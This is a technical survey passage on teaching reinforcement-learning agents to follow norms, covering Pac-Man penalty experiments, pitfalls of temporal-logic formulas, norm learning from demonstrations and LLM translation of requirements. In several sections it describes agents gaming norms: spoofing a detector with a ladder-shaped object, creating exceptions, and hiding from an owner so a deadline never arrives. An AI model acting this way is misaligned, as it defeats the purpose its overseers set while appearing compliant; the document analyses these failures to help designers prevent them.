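G is the task reward in one game and vᵢ is the number of times the agent breaks norm i. Dividing by the highest possible values puts them on the same scale. The rank of norm i is k(i), with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base b sets how much each rank counts compared with the one below. For a large enough b, the best policy by this score is the same as under a strict ranking. At b = 1, a norm at any rank counts as much as the task.

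If b is 10, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100. If a trip is worth 1 and a collision breaks that norm completely, the car should leave the garage whenever the risk of a collision is below 1%. If b were 100, the limit would be 0.01%. Choosing b therefore implicitly sets how much risk is acceptable.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

The convex hull is far too large to compute for Pac-Man, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by trial. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies with each combination, ran each policy for 1,000 games, and computed the score with b at 10. A search algorithm used the results so far to choose the next combination.

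This saves memory but takes more computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains each policy for that long takes about 2,500 core-hours. The search does not need the transition probabilities, though. On the merchant's map, the same kind of search found different penalties from the 2025 method, but both sets led to the same policy.

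The Pac-Man maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. The agents received 83 features of the game along with the states of the norms' automata. They learned with either a deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network replaces the table of Q estimates, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

Four norms made up the six sets: the "vegan" ban on eating ghosts, a permission to eat blue ones, the "hungry" duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost. When "hungry" and "vegan" conflict, "hungry" ranks higher.

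For the final results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each algorithm and set of norms, and tested each for 10,000 games. In the table, "deadline missed" is the share of games in which Pac-Man broke the hungry norm, and "forbidden ghosts" is the average number per game.

| Norms | Deadline missed, DQN | Deadline missed, PPO | Forbidden ghosts, DQN | Forbidden ghosts, PPO | Games won, DQN | Games won, PPO |
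|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (counted as if both applied) | 64.7% | 72.7% | 3.71 | 3.64 | 84% | 85% |
| Vegan | – | – | 0.009 | 0.005 | 93% | 89% |
| Vegan, blue permitted | – | – | 0.053 | 0.024 | 90% | 88% |
| Hungry | 12.1% | 5.6% | – | – | 82% | 83% |
| Hungry and vegan | 40.6% | 3.6% | 0.093 | 1.03 | 18% | 82% |
| Hungry and vegan, blue permitted | 17.3% | 4.8% | 0.206 | 0.400 | 89% | 86% |
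| Hungry and vegan, give up a turn | 11.9% | 3.3% | 0.860 | 1.10 | 77% | 90% |

PPO had little trouble with the hungry norm when it was the only norm, cutting violations from 0.727 to 0.056 per game. The norm has a deadline, and the agent learned it without a model in a much larger environment than the merchant's map.

When the two norms conflict, Pac-Man does best to eat exactly one ghost early in the game. The PPO agent came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game, but it ate a second ghost in 5.6% of games.

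DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. It ate at least one ghost in only about 9% of games, so in roughly half of all games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. That is possible only if its score never reached 100 in those games, so the deadline never came and DQN kept both norms because it scored too low.

The comparison between the algorithms is not entirely fair to DQN. Neufeld and colleagues searched for the penalties with whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary tests, which was PPO for this pair of norms, and then gave the same penalties to DQN. But DQN had also done much worse in those tests, where they set the penalties by hand.

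Adding the duty to give up a turn made DQN much better at meeting the deadline. An extra norm cannot make the other two easier to keep, so the improvement probably came from the different penalties, or from the extra penalty happening to help training.

The row with blue ghosts permitted contains no real conflict, since eating a blue ghost satisfies everything. It also shows that the search can miss good penalties. Neufeld and colleagues tested a second set of penalties for these norms, which does better on the score that the search was supposed to maximise. With the second set, DQN missed the deadline in 7.8% of games instead of 17.3%, ate 0.052 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.206, and won slightly more games.

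Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game, still with the automaton states as extra inputs. It learned the vegan norm very well, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. With the hungry norm alone, it missed the deadline in 13.9% of games and won 65%. For the combinations of conflicting norms, training did not produce policies good enough to report. They attribute this to the delay in the penalty for not eating a ghost, which comes only at 100 points and is hard to learn from when eating a ghost is penalized immediately.

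### What can be said for strict ranking

The Pac-Man study supports the looser score in one respect. Neufeld and colleagues recomputed which penalties would have been chosen for other values of b, under the norms that permit eating blue ghosts. Raising b made Pac-Man only slightly better at meeting the deadline, but it ate many more orange ghosts. Few people who ranked the first norm higher would have wanted that result.

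But the score also implicitly sets how many violations of one norm are as bad as one violation of another, which a strict ranking does not need. With b at 10, missing the deadline subtracts 100 points. Pac-Man can eat at most two orange ghosts per game, so each one subtracts 10/2 = 5. One missed deadline is therefore as bad as eating 20 orange ghosts. If the designer added two more power pellets, Pac-Man could eat up to four orange ghosts, and each would subtract only 2.5, so breaking the same norm would be half as serious.

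A ranking is also easier to state and to argue about than numerical weights. People may readily agree that preventing injuries comes before preventing rude interruptions, even if they cannot say how many interruptions equal one injury. A reader can object to the order in "no collisions, then no speeding, then arrive on time", but would find it harder to object to a base of 10.

The garage problem depends partly on how the designer states the norm. If the top norm is "keep the risk of a collision below one in a million per trip", all policies that meet the limit tie for first place. The lower norms and the passenger's interests can then be used to rank those policies, and the car leaves the garage if it can drive that safely. Someone still has to choose the limit, but it concerns only collisions, and a more valuable trip does not raise it.

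Learning with such limits is also an unsolved problem. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the few earlier methods lack theoretical guarantees because the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on, does not apply to them. Those methods can also fail to reach the goal in practice. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a different method that adjusts the policy directly, which they say could address both problems.

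## Where the specifications come from and how they go wrong

Shields, restraining bolts and rankings all start from formulas that somebody has already written. Writing them is harder than the merchant's norms suggest. Take the rule "return what you borrow in good time", and suppose it has to guide a household robot that borrows a neighbour's ladder. As an achievement obligation, it becomes:

□(borrow → (return R ¬due))

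Each label in this short formula forces a choice that the English sentence leaves open.

| Choice | One reading | Another reading | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot takes the ladder with the owner's consent | The robot has a ladder that belongs to someone else | The owner left the ladder in the robot's garage by mistake |
| Deadline | Seven days after the loan | The owner asks for the ladder | The owner needs it on day 2, or never asks |
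| Returning | The ladder is in the owner's shed | The owner knows the ladder is back | The owner buys a new one without looking in the shed |
| After a failure | The duty lapses | The duty continues, with an apology | The robot still has the ladder on day 8 |

The formula does not cover the last row. In a normative restraining bolt, the automaton returns to "idle" after a missed achievement obligation. The robot would get one penalty at the deadline and could then keep the ladder forever without further penalty. To prevent this, the designer must add a norm that the violation triggers.

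A badly chosen label can also cancel the duty altogether. Suppose the designer uses `in_shed` for returning, and the labels at each step describe the state in which the robot acts, together with its action. When the robot takes the ladder, the ladder is still in the shed, so `borrow` and `in_shed` are true at the same step. That fulfils "in_shed R ¬due" at once, and the robot never has to bring the ladder back. Starting the duty one step later, with the weak next operator N, solves the problem:

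□(borrow → N(in_shed R ¬due))

Someone also has to build detectors for these labels. A camera can show that the robot is carrying a ladder, but not whether the ladder was lent, given or stolen, because that depends on what the robot and the owner agreed. Detector errors matter more for norms that reach over time. A mistake by a helmet detector misjudges one step. But if a ladder is lent for 30 days, and a camera that checks the shed once a day wrongly reports it as returned one time in 50, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and a single false report ends the duty. An agent trained with this camera might also learn to cause false reports by leaving a ladder-shaped object in the shed.

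### Formulas from a rule base

A designer can avoid writing temporal formulas by hand by stating the norms as rules and letting a program derive the formulas. Neufeld and colleagues gave an algorithm for this in 2022. It uses defeasible deontic logic, like the normative supervisor, and runs once, before training:

1. Take every possible set of labels in turn and give it to the theorem prover as the facts, along with the norms.
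2. If the prover derives an obligation but cannot prove that the facts fulfil it, add the set to a list of bad states.
3. For each bad state, add each available action to the facts and run the prover again. If the facts now fulfil every obligation, take the state off the list and make that action mandatory there.
4. In every other state, prohibit any action that leads to an unfulfilled obligation.

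Step 3 is for norms such as stopping at a red light. The labels include "red light" but not "stop", because stopping is something the agent does. Without this step, every red light would be a bad state.

Each bad state then becomes a clause in a formula, written □¬(…) with the state's labels in the brackets. As printed in the paper, the clause lists only the labels that are present, which causes a problem for positive duties. Suppose the labels are `riding` and `helmet`, and cyclists must wear helmets. The set {riding} is bad, and its clause is □¬riding, which bans cycling even with a helmet. Including the missing labels in negated form gives the intended norm, □¬(riding ∧ ¬helmet). The paper's proof that the formula is true of exactly the compliant traces also needs these negated labels. The merchant's ban on dangerous areas is unaffected, because being in danger is a violation whatever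 else is true.

The number of label sets doubles with each added label. The merchant game in that paper has 29 labels, which makes about 537 million sets. At a thousandth of a second per set, the first two steps would take about six days. The formula printed for the pacifist merchant has only four clauses, one for each combination of carrying wood and carrying ore, so the run that produced it probably used only the labels the norms depend on.

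Actions cause another difficulty. In this version of the game the labels describe only states, so the algorithm has to describe an action by its effects. Felling a tree with the action "extract" becomes "at a tree now, at loose wood next". For the Environmentally Friendly Merchant, which may fell a tree only if it has no wood, the clause is:

□((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ ○ at_wood))

Suppose the merchant is carrying wood and standing at a tree, and the next cell already has loose wood in it. Walking there also changes the label from "at a tree" to "at loose wood", so the formula forbids the step although the merchant has felled nothing. Neufeld and colleagues point this out themselves. Their later papers include the chosen action among the labels, so the norm can ban "extract" directly.

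Like the supervisor's table of violations, the algorithm tests each set of labels separately, so it cannot produce a formula for a duty with a deadline. The designer could add a label such as `owes_visit`, that an automaton keeps up to date, and a rule against owing a visit at sundown. But the designer would first have to build the automaton by formalising the trigger, the duty and its end by hand. The algorithm would contribute only the exceptions and definitions. When one duty depends on the violation of another, the algorithm also returns only the primary duty.

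### Norms learned from behaviour

Another approach is to learn the norms by watching people who already follow them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for an LTL formula that explains recorded behaviour. They measure how badly a trace fits a formula by the smallest discounted number of steps one would have to skip to make the formula true, much as their planner counts suspended norms.

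Kasenberg and Scheutz subtract a formula's cost under random behaviour in the same environment from its cost on the recorded behaviour, because a low cost alone doesn't rule out "always true", which fits any behaviour. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the recorded merchants never enter a dangerous cell and a random walker spends four steps per run in one. The formula "never enter danger" then scores 0 − 4 = −4, and "always true" scores 0. Lower scores are better, so "never enter danger" is preferred. A second objective favours short formulas. They used genetic programming, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best candidates, to find formulas in two simple environments.

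The comparison with random behaviour removes trivial formulas, but it does not separate duties from habits and desires. Merchants go to the market to earn money, and random walkers rarely get there, so "eventually reach the market" would score well even if nobody were obliged to go. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) compare norm inference with methods that infer a reward function, using some demonstrators that follow norms and others that only maximise reward. They liken their approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, an observer can use an inferred norm to predict the merchants' behaviour well even if the norm is not their reason for going to the market.

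Scheutz and Little use a simpler rule in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted and every other action as forbidden. They tested this in a simulated supermarket where a shopper had to fetch a basket. The learner watched 1,000 runs by an agent already trained with penalties for violations. Of the 349 positions where the shopper had a choice, the learner found an obligatory action in 278, or 80%.

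With so few choices left, the learner completed the task nearly every time from the start of its own training. An ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. The learner also committed no violations, because it never tried anything the demonstrator hadn't done.

But most of those 278 obligations probably reflect only the demonstrator's preferred route to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one, and that a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient. More varied demonstrators would turn many of these obligations into permissions. The rule also assumes that every action succeeds. If an action fails and leaves the learner in a state no demonstrator visited, every action there counts as forbidden.

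To find more general norms, Scheutz and Little compared two complete shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce. They looked at the places both shoppers visited and recorded which facts had changed from one place to the next. From these changes they derived four duties, each to be fulfilled at some point: have a basket, have something in it, pay, and be at the exit. A shopper who left without buying anything would violate these norms. The actual norm is to pay for whatever you take before you leave. Taking something triggers the duty and leaving is the deadline, but the trigger cannot be inferred from two trips that both ended in a purchase.

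A learner can infer little about deadlines from good behaviour either. If three neighbours returned ladders after two, three and five days, the deadline could be day 6 or day 60. Kasenberg and Scheutz's score would favour day 6, because random behaviour violates an earlier deadline more often. If every demonstrator complies, the learner never sees what someone should do after a failure.

A learner can fill some of these gaps by asking. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that keeps a large set of candidate LTLf formulas, finds a trace that satisfies one but not another, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. The learner then discards every candidate that contradicts the answer. For example, it may be unsure whether a delivery robot must deliver something at some point after each pickup or must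 do so before the next pickup. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the first rule, so the teacher's answer decides between them.

In tests with 36 target formulas, the learner identified every target when it compared all the candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers if traces could contain any events, and 2.5 if they had to be possible in a given environment. Hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

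The teacher was a program that already had the target formula, so it never mislabelled a trace. If a person mislabelled even one, the learner would permanently discard the correct formula. The method also considers only formulas up to a certain size. A 30-day deadline written with "next" needs about 30 operators, and there are far too many formulas of that size to enumerate, so someone would have to supply a label for the due date. Even so, asking "Is day 20 acceptable?" is a much more direct way to find a deadline than waiting for a neighbour to miss it.

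### Translation by language models

Most norms already exist as sentences, so a language model could perhaps translate them into formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models released in 2025 on 15 software requirements. Each model translated each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. At least one of a model's five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone still has to identify the correct one.

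The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly defined labels (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had broken the requirement. Another 18 formulas lacked a temporal operator.

One of the hardest requirements was a permission with exceptions. It allows operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. The models got it right only 17% of the time. GPT 5-mini's version was, in effect:

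□((automatic ∧ ¬condition_1 ∧ ¬condition_2) → ○ override_allowed)

If either special condition holds, the left side is false and the whole formula is true, whether or not the system allows an override. The formula therefore permits an override when neither condition holds, but does not ban one when either does. It is easy to make the same error with the ladder, since "If the owner is away, the robot may keep the ladder overnight" does not forbid the robot to keep it when the owner is at home.

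Other studies found similar errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 aerospace requirements. GPT-4o was good at finding the basic facts in a sentence but bad at combining them. In one case it treated "unless" as a simple "not", and so left out when the duty should end.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that only 27.8% of its system's formulas were equivalent to the reference formulas, compared with 13% to 15% for three older general-purpose models given five examples. These figures are not comparable with Newcomb and Ochoa's, because that study used different requirements and had people judge the formulas.

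The more useful result is that 86.2% of the system's formulas passed the automatic checks. They had correct syntax, some trace could satisfy them, and they were not trivially true. At least 58% of all its formulas therefore passed every check and still had the wrong meaning. The ladder rule without "in good time" would pass too:

□(borrow → ◇ return)

As with the merchant's "some day" norm, a robot could put off the return forever, and no finite part of its trace would prove a violation.

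Language models can also produce the rules that the synthesis algorithm takes as input. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models translate part of an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. The best configurations reproduced 36 of the 52 expert-written rules. The models always labelled duties, bans and permissions correctly, and most errors were in the choice of basic facts.

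A perfect score might not mean much. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced people translated the same sections of copyright law. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Model output that differs from the reference may therefore be a mistake, or it may reflect an interpretation that another expert would share.

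Sometimes a requirement is unclear before anyone translates it. *LTLGuard* (2026) mentions a test requirement that reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". Its meaning remained unclear even with the reference formula. A translator should send such a sentence back to its writer, as it should a sentence containing "in good time".

### Complying with the formula and defeating its purpose

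A formula can match the sentence it formalises and still fail when an agent optimises against it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, introduces this problem as norm avoidance, using the example of a "vegan" Pac-Man. To protect itself, Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost, but only if it is right next to one. Since ghosts are worth points, it has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

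In the thesis, an exception "defeats" a norm, and an action is non-compliant if it does what the norm would otherwise forbid. A violation is a non-compliant action while the norm is undefeated, so an agent that first creates an exception commits no violation. Alcaraz calls a non-compliant action under a defeated norm avoidant unless it has an excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
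- The agent defeated the norm while reaching one of its goals by a fully compliant path, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Read literally, the definition requires both excuses. But the thesis's tests accept either one, and an exception the agent did not cause could hardly satisfy the second excuse.

To detect avoidance, the agent learns how likely each action is to defeat a norm. It is responsible for an exception if it had an alternative that was less likely to bring the exception about. Alcaraz proposes three strict rankings based on this idea. All of them put avoiding violations first:

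- Lex next avoids non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two aims before reward, which are to reach the goals and then to avoid non-compliance of any kind.
- Lex-O is like Lex-C, but it excuses an exception that the agent created on a compliant path to another goal.

He tested them in six small environments without chance, alongside an agent that only maximised reward.

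| Situation | Intended behaviour | Agents that managed it |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | All four |
| The same, with a longer detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy power from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool | Use the best amount and buy nothing | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
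| The same, but the household can share pool energy with its neighbours | Share energy, then buy power | Lex-O |
| A tram may exceed the speed limit if it is late, and waiting brings more passengers | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | Wait, keep to the limit, and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-maximising agent got one case right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. Alcaraz built the cases to cover the distinctions in his definition, so the results show that the rankings implement it but don't measure how often the rankings would work elsewhere. The fourth case is also debatable. Alcaraz considers it right to reach both goals, but notes that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which shares the energy and buys nothing.

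Chance would make responsibility harder to assign. Almost any two routes differ slightly in how likely they are to make a tram late, so a tram that took the slightly riskier one and then met an unexpected delay would be responsible for its lateness. Errors in the learned estimates would have the same effect. Ignoring small differences would help, but it would also allow small, deliberate delays.

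Lex-O also depends on the list of goals. Someone who adopts a dog and walks it during a lockdown has an excuse if they wanted a dog anyway, but not if they wanted only the walk. An artificial agent cannot lie about its goals under Alcaraz's method, because the designer supplies them. But if the designer carelessly lists "own a dog" as a goal, the agent has an excuse for every adoption.

### Preventing the trigger and moving the deadline

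A conditional norm with a deadline offers other ways out that need no exception. The agent can prevent the trigger, or it can keep the deadline from arriving. Suppose the ladder is due when its owner asks for it:

□(borrow → (return R ¬asked))

A robot that stays out of the owner's sight and ignores the doorbell may never hear the request, so the deadline never comes and the robot can keep the ladder. A learner can learn to do this without planning it if it finds that runs in which it meets the owner tend to end in a penalty. The Pac-Man agent that often finished below 100 points also avoided the penalty for missing its deadline, though it may simply have played badly. Rewarding compliance instead of penalising violations makes an inactive norm even more attractive, as the stalling merchant showed.

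Alcaraz's rankings would not detect the robot's trick, because no exception defeats the norm and no step is non-compliant. If a missing trigger counted as an exception, a neighbour who never borrows anything would seem to be escaping the duty to return things. The thesis in effect does treat a missing trigger this way in its pavement example, where the ban applies only if the road is clear.

Preventing a trigger is often what the norm's author would want. A robot that won't have time to return a ladder should not borrow it, and the owner loses nothing if it doesn't. But a robot that must help any injured person it sees can also prevent the trigger by turning its camera away, and the injured person still needs help. Whether avoidance is legitimate therefore depends on whether the people the norm protects are as well off as if the agent had fulfilled the duty, and the formula contains no information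 about this.

The same test works for deadlines. Asking the owner for another week is legitimate because the owner can refuse, but hiding from the owner is not, because it leaves the owner no way to end the loan. Returning the ladder on the last day and borrowing it again an hour later is harmless if nobody else needs it, but a nuisance if someone is waiting.

Designers can close some of these gaps by choosing triggers and deadlines that the agent cannot influence. "An injured person is nearby" is a better trigger than "the robot sees an injured person", although it is harder to detect. For the ladder, the deadline could be the owner's request or the thirtieth day, whichever comes first. Hiding could then postpone the deadline only until the thirtieth day, but an owner who needs the ladder on day 2 would still have to find the robot.
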